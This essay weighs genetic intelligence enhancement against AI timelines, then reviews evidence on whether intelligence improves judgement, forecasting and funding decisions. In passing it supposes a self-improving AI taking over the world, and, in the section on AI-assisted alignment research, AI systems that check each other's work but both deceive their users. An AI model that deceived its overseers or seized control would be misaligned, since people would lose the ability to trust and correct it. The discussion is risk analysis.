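A child from an embryo chosen in December 2026 would be born in about September 2027, turn 15 in 2042 and turn 25 in 2052. TsviBT expects a delay of at least 15 to 20 years before such children could help, and a commenter on TsviBT's March 2026 post estimated 20 to 25 years. Those dates assume today's methods, which offer only small gains. If methods for large gains took ten more years to develop, the first strongly enhanced researchers would start work between about 2052 and 2062.

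AI developers expect to move much faster. In November 2026, Digg reported that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, provisionally put the chance of "minimal AGI" arriving before 2028 at 65%. He defines minimal AGI as an AI that can do the kinds of mental work people typically can. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, when the child from the December embryo would be about six months old.

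In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its AI agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by type of task. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

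TsviBT has in mind a more powerful AI than Legg does, one that could improve itself and would probably take over the world soon after its creation. He accepts that genetic enhancement is almost useless if such an AI arrives within 15 years, but he thinks nobody should be more than 80% sure that it will. His main reason is that current AI systems got most of their abilities by imitating human work and still need far more examples than people do to learn something new. He also doubts that AI help with programming speeds up the most important research.

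His first argument has become weaker. In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for more than a century, so they could not have copied the proofs. METR's finding that AI was probably responsible for most of Anthropic's acceleration also weakens his case, although METR mainly measured tasks that are easy to check. His claim that nobody knows how many ideas are still missing is more convincing. OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the tasks that would take a person an afternoon. That is a reason to keep some probability on AGI taking several decades, but not to assume it won't arrive before 2055.

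### Is ten years' head start worth a percentage point?

TsviBT argues that enhancement is worth pursuing even if AGI will probably come first. Suppose work done today lets enhanced people make the world safe in 40 years instead of 50. This helps only if AGI would otherwise have arrived in that decade, so the benefit is the probability of AGI arriving then. TsviBT puts this probability at "a percentage point or something", even for someone who thinks AGI is more likely than not within 15 years.

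We can check this by assuming that AGI, until it arrives, has the same chance of arriving each year. If there is a 50% chance that it comes within 15 years, the chance that it hasn't come after t years is 2^(−t/15), which is 15.7% at 40 years and 9.9% at 50. The difference of 5.8 percentage points would be the benefit if enhanced people were certain to succeed. If they succeed one time in five, the benefit is about 1.2 points, close to what he claimed.

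If the median time to AGI is five years, the chance that AGI hasn't arrived is 0.39% after 40 years and 0.10% after 50. The difference is 0.29 percentage points, or 0.06 points after multiplying by a one-in-five chance of success.

| Median wait for AGI | Risk reduction if success is certain | If success is one in five | One in five, after a 20-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 5.8 points | 1.2 points | 2.9 points |
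| 6.6 years | 1.0 points | 0.2 points | 1.6 points |
| 5 years | 0.3 points | 0.06 points | 0.9 points |

The middle row is an example from the *FAQ*, in which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year. TsviBT calls this assumption extremely aggressive and says the head start is still worth about 1%, which is correct if success is certain. The assumption is also very close to the view he rejects, since it implies a 79% chance of AGI within 15 years.

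The benefit depends almost entirely on the possibility that AGI takes much longer than most forecasters expect. Someone might be 80% confident in the five-year median but think there is a 20% chance that AGI is much harder, with a median of 40 years. For that person, the ten-year head start is worth about 0.37 points, nearly all of it from the 20% chance. That is six times as much as for someone who is certain of the five-year median. So TsviBT has a good point against anyone who dismisses enhancement because AGI will *probably* come soon.

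But the calculation favors enhancement in other ways. It assumes that AGI kills everyone if it comes first. If that chance is only one in five, every figure shrinks to a fifth, and the 1.2 points become about 0.2. The calculation also counts only the benefits of enhancement, although enhanced people could bring AGI forward. And it assumes that enhancement arrives ten years sooner, which is a lot. With a 15-year median for AGI and a one-in-five chance of success, bringing enhancement forward by only one year, from year 50 to year 49, is worth about 0.09 points.

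Even 0.09 points would be a great achievement for a small group, if it were real. TsviBT argues that one more person can make an unusual difference because enhancement is so neglected, and asks whether you would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety or the third working on speeding up enhancement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 grant round has since brought some money into the field. But being third in a field is valuable only if the field can succeed, and the 3,000th safety researcher could start work before 2052.

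### Stopping AI first

A pause in AI development would make enhancement much more valuable. The last column of the table assumes that governments stop AGI completely for 20 years, starting now, and that its yearly chance of arriving afterwards is the same as before. With a five-year median, the value of the head start rises from 0.06 points to 0.9. In this model, as TsviBT says, extending the pause by a year is worth exactly as much as getting enhancement a year sooner.

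Yudkowsky and Soares go further and treat stopping AI development as a precondition. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, says that enhancement is "not a plan that can run alongside AI development". They do not expect even people well beyond Einstein's level to solve alignment under the pressure of a race, but they hope that a large number of enhanced researchers could solve it given years or decades. They call enhancement the most promising of several things to try after a shutdown, and say that people who dislike the idea can still join them in demanding the shutdown and argue about enhancement later.

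TsviBT also wants a pause, but he thinks work on enhancement should go ahead at full speed whether or not there is one. He says that pausing without using the time to find a lasting solution is like bailing water out of a boat without patching the hull.

The two positions are compatible in practice, because a project that takes 30 years has to start well before anyone needs the results. But if AGI would otherwise arrive in about 2032, Yudkowsky and Soares are right that enhancement achieves almost nothing without a stop. The stop would have to be very long. A ten-year pause starting now would end before any strongly enhanced child was old enough for school, and perhaps before any had been born.

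No company or government has agreed to anything like this. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Fifteen years is 130 times as long as six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, partly because other work continues. A treaty could achieve much more than one company. But anyone relying on enhancement has to expect governments to keep it in force for a generation, while the technology it forbids becomes cheaper and easier to build.

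### Could AI do the safety research instead?

AI systems are already here, and they don't need 20 years to grow up. Many AI researchers therefore hope to have them solve alignment.

*If Anyone Builds It* gives two main objections to relying on AI to solve alignment. First, if the best human researchers can't solve the problem, an AI that can solve it would have to be intelligent enough to be dangerous. People would be trusting the AI before they had the method for making it trustworthy. Second, developers have no reliable way to tell a good answer from a bad one. They can train an AI to play chess because they can see who wins, but they have no set of correct alignment solutions to train it on.

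The first objection assumes that alignment needs one great insight. If researchers can break much of it into smaller jobs, such as running experiments or searching for flaws in a model, AI systems too weak to take over could do a lot of the work. The AI system that beat human experts on one safety problem is encouraging, but nobody knows how much of alignment consists of similar problems.

The second objection is stronger. People can trust an AI's mathematical proof because a computer can check every line, but no program can check whether a plan for controlling a superintelligent AI will work. Still, checking an argument is often easier than inventing it, and one AI can look for mistakes in another's work. But if both systems miss the same mistakes, or both deceive their users, their agreement is very weak evidence that the argument is sound.

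A commenter on TsviBT's post proposed aligning an AI first and then using it to develop human enhancement quickly and safely. This order makes sense if unenhanced people can align an AI, but Yudkowsky and Soares believe they can't, in which case the plan would fail at the first step.

The work of enhanced researchers would also be hard to check. If nobody today can recognise a correct solution to alignment, governments could not recognise one written by a genius either. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that enhanced people would share ordinary human motives, so others would have less reason to suspect a trick. They also expect enhanced researchers to know when their own solutions are right. Today's alignment researchers may be fooling themselves, as medieval alchemists did when they were sure they were close to turning lead into gold. Einstein, by contrast, worked out general relativity from very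 little evidence, and Yudkowsky and Soares hope that enhanced researchers would be right even more reliably.

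## Do more intelligent people judge better?

Yudkowsky and Soares are relying on enhanced researchers to have good judgement as well as technical ability. We can get some idea of whether they would by looking at how well intelligent people judge now.

### Why so few of the cleverest people work on AI risk

A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* thought that strategic competence has little to do with intelligence. The commenter estimated that about 11 million people have IQs above 145. Almost none of them, not even the mathematician Terence Tao, work on AI risk. The commenter also complained that people had taken a very long time to write down even obvious strategic arguments about AI. If strategic incompetence is humanity's main problem, enhancement might do little to fix it while creating more and harder strategic problems.

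The figure of 11 million came from an AI chatbot, whose calculation used a mean IQ of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 for the whole world. That puts 0.135% of 8.2 billion people, or about 11 million, above 145. But someone pointed out in reply that the mean of 100 comes from rich, healthy countries, and that the world average is lower. With a mean of 90, the number above 145 falls to about 1 million. The original commenter then recalculated by region and got 7.5 million, including 6.1 million in East Asia.

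None of these numbers deserves much trust. A score of 145 is so far above average that a small error in the estimated average greatly changes the number of people who reach it. In the regional estimate, raising the assumed Chinese average from 103 to 104 adds a million people. Nobody knows the Chinese average that precisely, partly because testers may have drawn too many people from Beijing and Shanghai. Many poorer countries have no large, representative sample, and children's scores there may partly reflect little schooling or unfamiliarity with such tests.

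The count matters less than the comparison with everyone else. Suppose 3,000 people work on AI safety and a tenth of them have IQs above 145. If there are 7.5 million people above 145 in the world, about one in 25,000 of them works on AI safety, compared with about one in 3 million of everyone else. Almost none of the cleverest people would do this work, as we should expect of any small field, but they would be about 120 times as likely as others to do it. If there were 11 million people above 145, the ratio would be about 80, and if there were 1 million, it would be about 900. The one-tenth is a guess, and a high ratio wouldn't prove that intelligent people have better judgement, since research jobs of all kinds tend to go to them.

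Many of the people who stay away may also disagree about the risk or prefer other work. The commenter treats their absence from the field as a failure of judgement, but it is one only if the risk is large. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny could cite the same absence as evidence that clever people judge well.

### Who predicts world events best?

Forecasting tournaments are more useful because forecasts can eventually be checked against events. The best-known example is the work of the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a tournament run by a research agency of the US intelligence services. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts made by 743 people over two years. The 199 questions included whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a certain date and whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president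 of Syria.

They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities. If someone gives an event a 75% chance and it happens, the score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. The forecasters averaged 0.30, while someone who gave every possible answer the same probability would have scored 0.53.

More intelligent people did better, but the relationship was modest:

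| | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Updating forecasts more often | 0.49 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Spending longer on a forecast | 0.30 |
| Raven's matrices, a test of finding patterns | 0.23 |
| Several intelligence tests combined | 0.22 |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 |
| Training in probability | 0.17 |
| Open-mindedness towards opposing evidence | 0.10 |

A correlation of 0.23 means that a forecaster who scored one standard deviation higher than another on Raven's matrices would be the better forecaster about 57% of the time, not much more than the 50% expected by chance.

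Frequent updating had the strongest link with accuracy, partly because events get easier to predict as their date approaches. When Mellers and colleagues counted only each person's first forecast on a question, the benefit of updating disappeared and the other links remained strong. More intelligent forecasters owed part of their advantage to revising their predictions more often, which anyone can choose to do.

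However, these forecasters all had at least a bachelor's degree, and they did about as well as MIT students on a three-question test of resisting tempting wrong answers. Differences in ability tend to predict less when everyone in a group is able. If the forecasters' intelligence varied only half as much as the general population's, the standard statistical correction would raise the correlation from 0.22 to about 0.41.

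Later research found a much closer relationship. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) gave 1,194 people a long set of reasoning tests and asked them to forecast 36 quantities that change over time, from subjects such as economics, politics and entertainment. Test performance correlated with forecasting accuracy at about 0.67. With that correlation, a person who scores one standard deviation higher than another on the tests has a 74% chance of being the better forecaster.

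The difference between correlations of 0.22 and 0.67 is too large for the narrow range of ability in the earlier study to explain alone. The tournament forecasters would have had to vary only a quarter as much as Merkle's participants. Merkle's tests were probably also more accurate, since the full set took about 103 minutes. Predicting a number is more like taking a reasoning test than predicting what Assad will do is. Careless participants may also have raised the correlation by rushing through both the tests and the forecasts.

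Several of the tests were not ordinary intelligence tests. One of the most informative measured denominator neglect, the mistake of thinking that 9 chances in 100 are better than 1 in 10 because 9 is bigger than 1. Another asked people to revise a probability after seeing new evidence. In *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, Mark Himmelstein and colleagues report that skills like these help to predict accuracy even after taking general intelligence into account. Their one-hour test explains 75% of the variation in forecasters' accuracy, but part of that is because it includes some real forecasting questions. According to *the forecasting proficiency test*, a post in the newsletter *Telling the Future* about an earlier version, the reasoning tasks alone explained about 40%.

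The same post says that the test is better at picking out the worst forecasters than the best ones. Merkle and colleagues similarly found that most of their tests gave more information about people with low scores than about people with high ones. This makes the effect of large enhancements harder to predict, because the evidence is best for the difference between poor and average reasoners, while advocates of enhancement care most about people far beyond the top of the range.

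The same agency later ran a tournament called the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. Once as few as 20 questions had been settled, participants' past performance predicted their future accuracy better than their intelligence, thinking style and knowledge did.

Experience may also reduce the advantage of being clever. In Mellers's study, the correlation between Raven's scores and accuracy was 0.22 for the first 50 questions and only 0.10 for the last 50, by which time everyone had had plenty of practice and regular scores. Nobody gets that practice and feedback when judging existential risk, so the 0.22 may be more relevant. But the tournament's questions had clear answers and stayed open for an average of 109 days, so being good at them may be only loosely related to judging what a superintelligent AI would do.

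### Do clever people reason more fairly?

Forecasters in a tournament have good reason to set their wishes aside, because they will soon get a score. The leaders of an AI company have much more at stake and may never learn that an argument they dismissed was correct. Myside bias is the psychological term for the tendency to favour one's own side when weighing evidence. Stanovich, West and Toplak reviewed the research in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013) and concluded that this bias has very little to do with intelligence.

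In one experiment, researchers told some American students that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in another car in a crash. About 78% thought the United States should ban it. Other students read the same statistic about an American car, the Ford Explorer, and only 51% thought Germany should ban it. The gap was as large among students above the median in intelligence as among those below it.

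Another study looked at 15 subjects on which people's beliefs suited their own situation. Smokers, for instance, were less willing to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful, and heavier drinkers played down the risks of alcohol. The more intelligent students were no less biased on any of the 15. Earlier research had found that more intelligent people think of more arguments about an issue, but that intelligence is much more weakly related to how many of those arguments go against their own view.

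Most of the participants were university students, so a study of the whole population might find a stronger relationship between intelligence and bias. But some of the correlations were zero, and we would normally expect at least a weak one even among students. Some of the apparent bias may also be reasonable. For example, an American might think that Germany's car laws are none of her business.

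Intelligence does help when people know that they need to put their beliefs aside. In one type of puzzle, people are told to assume that everything that is smoked is good for the health and that cigarettes are smoked, and must then decide whether it follows that cigarettes are good for the health. More intelligent people are better at recognizing that it does, even though they know the conclusion is false. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* extends the point to other common errors, such as ignoring how common something is in general or being swayed by how a question is worded. Among students, these errors are also largely unrelated to intelligence when each person sees only one version of a problem, so that nothing alerts them to the possible error.

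So intelligent people may be able to be fair but often fail to notice when they need to be. This weakens the hope that smarter AI developers would see the danger by themselves. Intelligence may help more if a company requires its staff to write the best case against a project before approving it, because the requirement reminds them to be fair and intelligent staff should be better at following it.

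### Does intelligence make bias worse?

*Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), by the legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues, suggested that people who are good with numbers use their skill to defend their politics. The researchers showed 1,111 American adults the results of an imaginary experiment. In one version, 223 patients who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 patients who did not use it got better and 21 got worse. Patients who used the cream did worse, since 75% of them improved compared with 84% of those who didn't use it, but the cream can look effective because 223 is the biggest number. People who were better with numbers were more likely to interpret the results correctly.

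Other participants saw the same numbers presented as results from a study of whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime, and this time their answers depended on their politics. Among people poor with numbers, those whose political views the data supported were 25 percentage points more likely to read it correctly than those whose views it contradicted. Among people good with numbers, the gap was 45 points. The best explanation seemed to be that people good with numbers checked the calculation only when the obvious answer was unwelcome.

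This finding has not held up well. If it were a general rule, enhancement might make political conflict worse, but a preregistered replication by Emil Persson and colleagues (2021) did not reproduce it, and Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample of Americans. In a Swedish experiment about refugees and crime, people with more numerical ability were less biased. The claim that intelligence makes people more partisan therefore looks weak. There is better support for the claim that it gives them little protection against partisan bias, although the Swedish result counts against that too.

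### When good forecasters disagree about AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to find out whether able people would agree about existential risk if they had enough time to argue. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, and most of the others were experts on particular risks. They spent several months making forecasts, exchanging arguments in teams and revising their estimates, with prizes for both persuasiveness and accuracy.

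The superforecasters and AI experts hardly changed each other's minds about AI. At the end, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%, about eight times as high. Both groups were highly able, and superforecasters tend to do very well on intelligence tests. Yet at least one group's median estimate must be far from what the evidence justified.

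This gives some support to the idea that clever people who ignore AI risk have simply reached a different conclusion. But in a population of about 8 billion, a 0.38% chance of extinction means an expected toll of about 30 million deaths. A person who accepted the superforecasters' estimate could still think that far too few people worked on the problem.

The tournament also included short-run questions, and the Institute later scored those settled by 2025. Overall, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups expected much slower progress in AI than occurred, and the superforecasters did worse. Across four measures of AI ability, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of about 10%, and experts gave them about 25%. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025,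 and experts gave an 8.6% chance. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

If we had first trusted the two groups equally on the speed of AI progress, the Olympiad result alone should move us to about 79% in favour of the experts, because 8.6 / (8.6 + 2.3) = 0.79. But there were only four questions, and they are not independent, since faster AI progress would affect them all. Someone who correctly predicts how quickly AI will improve can also be wrong about whether it will kill anyone. In the Institute's analysis, people who did well on the short-run questions were not clearly more or less worried about extinction than those who did badly.

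The superforecasters' mistake still raises doubts about the case for enhancement. They usually start with how often similar things have happened before and adjust cautiously. This works well for elections and border disputes, but it can fail when a technology improves faster than anything in the historical record. More intelligence might help people notice when a good method has stopped working. The tournament offers little evidence of that, although it did not directly compare more and less intelligent people.

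### Von Neumann and preventive war

John von Neumann may have been the most intelligent person ever to advise a government on existential risk. He helped found game theory and modern computing, worked on the first atomic bombs, and astonished colleagues who had won Nobel prizes. He also thought the United States should attack the Soviet Union before it could build a large nuclear arsenal. After his death in 1957, *Life* magazine quoted him as saying, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?"

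Von Neumann's conclusion follows quite easily if war was bound to come. Suppose that an early attack would kill 50 million people, and that a later war between two fully armed powers would kill 500 million. If the later war is certain, attacking early saves 450 million lives. If the chance of a later war is 10%, the expected number of deaths is the same either way. Below 10%, it is better to wait, even before considering the morality of killing 50 million people. The arithmetic is simple, but the conclusion depends on the chance of a later war, which von Neumann could not determine mathematically.

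The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a nuclear war, so he was wrong if he thought that one was inevitable. It may still have been reasonable to think one likely. The two countries came close during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and peace may have depended partly on luck. But an attack would have had consequences that a simple calculation leaves out. The United States might have had to occupy the Soviet Union or bomb it repeatedly to stop it from rearming, and other governments would have learned that they needed nuclear weapons of their own.

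Von Neumann's case can show that exceptional intelligence does not guarantee good judgement about catastrophic risks, but not how often very intelligent people get such questions wrong, or whether they are wrong less often than everyone else. Niels Bohr and Leo Szilard were also brilliant, and they wanted international control of nuclear weapons. Some American military officers with no reputation for genius favoured preventive war, while President Truman, who had no university degree, publicly rejected it. We also remember von Neumann's opinion because it is shocking. To learn about the effect of intelligence, we would need the opinions of many people who had the same information but differed in ability.

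Von Neumann could argue for an attack but had no power to order one. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, contends that power comes mainly from the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate, not from brilliant strategy. That limits the damage a misguided genius can do through government, but it offers less protection against a researcher who can build something dangerous with a few colleagues. It also means an enhanced adviser with excellent judgement could still fail to persuade anyone.

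### More capable but not wiser

One commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* thought the strongest argument against enhancement was that people would become more capable but not wiser, as in the example of the three-year-old with an adult's strength. If the first treatments aimed at IQ, the commenter argued, they would produce "tech wizards" who, in role-playing game terms, had intelligence scores of 20 and wisdom scores of 10.

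TsviBT himself suggests that alignment work depends more than most work on traits that IQ measures poorly. A good researcher needs the humility to look for flaws in her own ideas, the patience to stay with a problem and the discipline to drop an interesting question that doesn't help. She must also reason soundly when no experiment can correct her. If progress depends on ability multiplied by these traits, doubling ability does nothing for someone who has none of them. He also worries that people who are used to being smarter than everyone around them could become overconfident and stop listening to advice.

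TsviBT, however, had earlier replied that judgement is itself a difficult mental task. He sees no clear limit to how much better people could get at it, and thinks they may have to get better to reduce existential risk substantially. He is partly right, since handling probabilities well is a mental skill that makes people better forecasters. But IQ doesn't measure every mental skill. Himmelstein's results suggest that some of what makes a good forecaster is separate from general intelligence, and fairness towards opposing views seems even more separate from it.

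How much a rise in IQ would improve judgement depends on how closely the two are connected. The table shows how the judgement of people who would have had an IQ of 100, but have 150 instead, would compare with that of people today. This assumes that judgement follows a normal curve and that extra IQ points improve it as much as the natural correlation implies.

| Correlation between IQ and judgement | Enhanced people in today's top 2.3% for judgement | Enhanced people with below-average judgement |
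|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 9% | 25% |
| 0.4 | 23% | 7% |
| 0.67 | 62% | 0.1% |

Even a weak correlation between intelligence and judgement would mean that enhancement produced many more people with excellent judgement. If the correlation were 0.2, about 9% of enhanced people would be in the top 2.3% for judgement, making them nearly four times as likely as others to be there. This supports TsviBT, particularly if a few outstanding researchers could solve alignment and others could recognise them. But a quarter of the enhanced people would have below-average judgement along with an IQ that only about one person in 2,300 has today. If one reckless person could cause a catastrophe, that quarter might matter more than the 9%.

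The real correlation probably depends on the kind of judgement. It may be close to 0.67 for short-run numerical forecasts and close to zero for being fair to an argument that threatens one's career. The table is also based on the untested assumption that raising someone's IQ would have the same effect as being born with a higher one. Clever people often have more education and more experience of hard decisions, which raising IQ would not automatically provide.

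The commenter who complained about wizards would prefer to raise wisdom directly, and imagined a "WQ" test to go with the IQ test. The commenter thought wisdom might be easier to teach than intelligence, but harder to raise with drugs or genetics because nobody can measure it well and gathering enough data would take too long. TsviBT is interested in measuring wisdom, and thinks better ideas combined with more intelligence could also make people wiser.

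The Forecasting Proficiency Test measures one part of good judgement in an hour, which is a start. Geneticists would still have to give a similar test to hundreds of thousands of people before they could build a useful polygenic score. Even then, they would be selecting for people who are good at estimating how likely an event is. A wise person must also decide what is worth doing, and be willing to abandon a project that has made her famous when new evidence counts against it.

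Teaching people to judge better is much quicker than waiting for people to be born with different genes. The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned some of its volunteers to training in probability, so the training probably caused their greater accuracy. The correlation between training and accuracy was 0.17, not far below the 0.22 for intelligence. The training taught people to look for comparable past cases, average several estimates and watch for wishful thinking.

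## Do more intelligent people allocate money better?

Even researchers with excellent judgement need funding. Suppose 100 projects apply to a funder that can afford 20, and only 20 of the 100 would reduce existential risk. A funder who chose at random would pay for about four useful projects, and a perfect judge would pay for all 20. If enhancement raised the number of useful applications from 20 to 30, the random funder would pay for about six, and the perfect judge would still pay for 20 because the budget covers no more. In this example, better choices could add up to 16 useful projects, while extra talent would add at most two.

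Funders of existential risk reduction rarely find out whether they chose well. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $1.5 million for SecureDNA, which screens synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences. If the grant cut the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic from 1% to 0.9%, the chance of ten years without one would rise from 90.4% to 91.4%. A decade without one would therefore be almost no evidence that the grant had worked.

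### Investors with their own money

There is little direct evidence on whether grantmakers with higher IQs make better grants. The closest good evidence comes from Finland, where most men do military service and take an intelligence test at about age 20. Researchers have matched the scores to records of what the men later did with their savings.

Shares have historically paid more than savings accounts, yet many people own none. Bloomberg News reported that among 158,044 conscripts, share ownership was 21 percentage points higher for the men with the top IQ scores than for those with the lowest. The army grades scores in nine bands. If scores follow a normal curve, the average man in the top band is about 65 IQ points above the average man in the bottom one, so the gap in ownership is about 5 percentage points for every 15 IQ points.

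Clever people also tend to earn more, which makes it easier to buy shares. But even among the highest-earning tenth of men, the gap in share ownership between top and bottom scorers was 15.7 percentage points, according to the magazine Financial Advisor. Grinblatt, Keloharju and Linnainmaa also compared siblings in *IQ and Stock Market Participation* (2009) and concluded that family background was unlikely to explain the result.

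Grinblatt, Keloharju and Linnainmaa (2012), in *IQ, trading behavior, and performance*, found that high scorers were also better at picking shares and timing their trades, and got better prices. They were less prone to the common mistake of selling shares that have risen while keeping those that have fallen. *IQ and Mutual Fund Choice*, by Grinblatt, Ikäheimo and colleagues (2012), reports that they also chose funds with lower fees. If two funds earn the same return before fees, the one that charges a percentage point less each year will leave an investor with about a third more after 30 years.

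So intelligence does seem to help people handle money, but the investors had advantages that a funder of AI safety research lacks. They could look up a fund's fee in its documents and see share prices change daily. Some of the benefit is also relative, since a trader who buys at a good price needs someone else to sell at a bad one. If everyone became smarter by the same amount, much of that advantage would cancel out. A grant that prevents a pandemic, by contrast, benefits everyone.

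### Long-Term Capital Management

The Finnish results cover the ordinary range of ability. The people who ran Long-Term Capital Management, an American hedge fund, were far above that range. John Meriwether, a famous bond trader, founded it in 1994, and his partners included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1997 for their work on pricing options. Investors made more than 40% in both 1995 and 1996, but the fund lost almost everything in 1998.

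It typically bought a bond that looked slightly cheap, bet against a nearly identical one that looked slightly expensive, and waited for the prices to converge. The profit on each trade was tiny, so the partners borrowed heavily. At the start of 1998 they had about $4.7 billion of capital and $125 billion of assets. A gain of half a percent on the assets would earn 13% on the capital, but a loss of 4% on the assets would wipe out the capital.

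In August 1998 Russia defaulted on part of its debt. Frightened investors worldwide rushed into the safest assets, and price gaps that should have narrowed got wider. The fund lost about 44% of its capital that month. In September the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which feared a wider crisis, brought together 14 banks and securities firms that put in $3.6 billion in exchange for 90% of the fund.

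The partners made an error of reasoning when they relied too much on trades in different markets not failing together. Suppose ten trades each have a one-in-ten chance of a bad month. If they are independent, all ten will go wrong once in 10 billion months on average. If a panic hits every market once a decade, all ten will go wrong once in 120 months. Rivals had also copied many of the fund's trades, so when one firm had to sell, everyone's positions lost value. More intelligence might help someone notice these connections, but Merton and Scholes understood the mathematics of risk about as well as anyone alive.

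The borrowing turned the error into a disaster. Many of the trades eventually made money, and the firms that took over the fund got their money back. With much less debt, the partners would have lost heavily that summer but stayed in business. They had also deliberately made the fund more fragile by returning $2.7 billion to outside investors at the end of 1997. If they had kept that money, it would have taken a 6% loss to ruin them.

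Bad incentives explain less, at least for the partners, who had much of their own wealth in the fund. The fund's lenders were more careless. Banks competed for its business and often lent without the usual safety margin. They didn't know how much it had borrowed elsewhere, though a banker of average ability could have insisted on being told.

We also remember this fund because it failed. Renaissance Technologies, founded by the mathematician James Simons and staffed largely by scientists, has made enormous profits for decades. Its success is a good reason not to conclude that brilliant people are bad with money. But even brilliant people can lose everything when one mistake is enough to ruin them, which is also the main worry about existential risk.

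### How well do experts choose research?

Grant reviewers are in a position more like that of existential-risk funders, because research may take years to produce useful results. The best evidence comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where panels of scientists score applications for medical research grants.

The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) studied more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Among these projects, a reviewer score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer patents. These differences remained after Li and Agha controlled for the applicants' previous publications, grants and universities, so reviewers were not just rewarding people who were already famous.

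Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the data and reached a much less favourable conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores in the top 20%, because the NIH now rejects most applications and reviewers mostly choose among good ones. Within that group, scores poorly predicted which projects would be productive.

The two results are compatible. Reviewers can tell a strong proposal from a weak one, and their scores predict real differences in average outcomes, but they can't reliably tell which of two strong proposals will do better. Neither team could see what the rejected applicants would have achieved with the money.

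Reviewers also disagree with each other. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018) recreated the NIH review process with 43 reviewers and 25 cancer research proposals, all of which the NIH had eventually funded. Two reviewers' ratings of the same proposal were no more alike than ratings of different proposals. Here, too, every proposal was fairly good, so the reviewers would probably have agreed more if some bad ones had been included.

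These reviewers were already highly able scientists, and nobody compared the more intelligent ones with the rest. But we can estimate roughly how much better reviewers would help. Suppose that 20% of the variation in one reviewer's ratings reflects real differences between proposals, and the rest is noise. Averaging three such reviewers raises the share to 43%. If enhancement doubled each reviewer's share to 40%, an average of three would reach 67%. A funder could also reach 67% by averaging eight ordinary reviewers, without waiting for enhanced children to grow up. However, averaging more reviewers only cancels out mistakes that differ from person to person. It would not correct a prejudice against an unusual idea that all the reviewers share.

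The rules attached to the money may matter more than the scores. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso (2011) compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similar scientists, all winners of early-career prizes, who mostly depended on NIH grants. The Institute funds people rather than projects, gives them at least five years and tolerates early failure, while the NIH grants had shorter terms and more closely defined goals. The Hughes scientists published 39% more papers than expected, and 96% more papers that ranked in the top 1% for citations. They also had more flops, as we would expect of people taking bigger risks.

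This was not a randomised experiment. The Hughes scientists received more money as well as more freedom, and the institute may have spotted promise that the researchers' data did not capture. Still, 96% is a very large difference between comparable groups. A funder who hired brilliant reviewers but gave everyone one-year grants with fixed targets might waste much of the reviewers' skill.

### The FTX Future Fund

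The FTX Future Fund had able staff, a lot of money and a particular interest in existential risk. Sam Bankman-Fried, an MIT physics graduate who had become a billionaire by founding the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched it with colleagues in February 2022. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and perhaps up to $1 billion. By the end of June it had committed about $132 million, partly through an open call and partly by giving outsiders budgets to distribute.

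In November FTX collapsed. Bankman-Fried had used billions of dollars of customers' deposits to cover the debts and spending of his trading firm, Alameda Research. The Future Fund's team resigned, and many of the people it had promised money never got it. Others had to give money back, including the charity group Effective Ventures, which agreed to return about $27 million. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

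None of this shows whether the team chose good projects. But the economist Tyler Cowen pointed out that hardly anyone connected with the fund had foreseen the existential risk to the fund itself, and said this made him sceptical of their ability to predict such risks more generally. His criticism is fair up to a point. Professional investors who had put hundreds of millions of dollars into FTX also missed the fraud, and detecting deliberate deception is a different skill from judging whether a new technology is dangerous. But the team didn't need to detect a fraud to know that cryptocurrency exchanges often fail, and it could have asked for the money in advance and promised only what it held.

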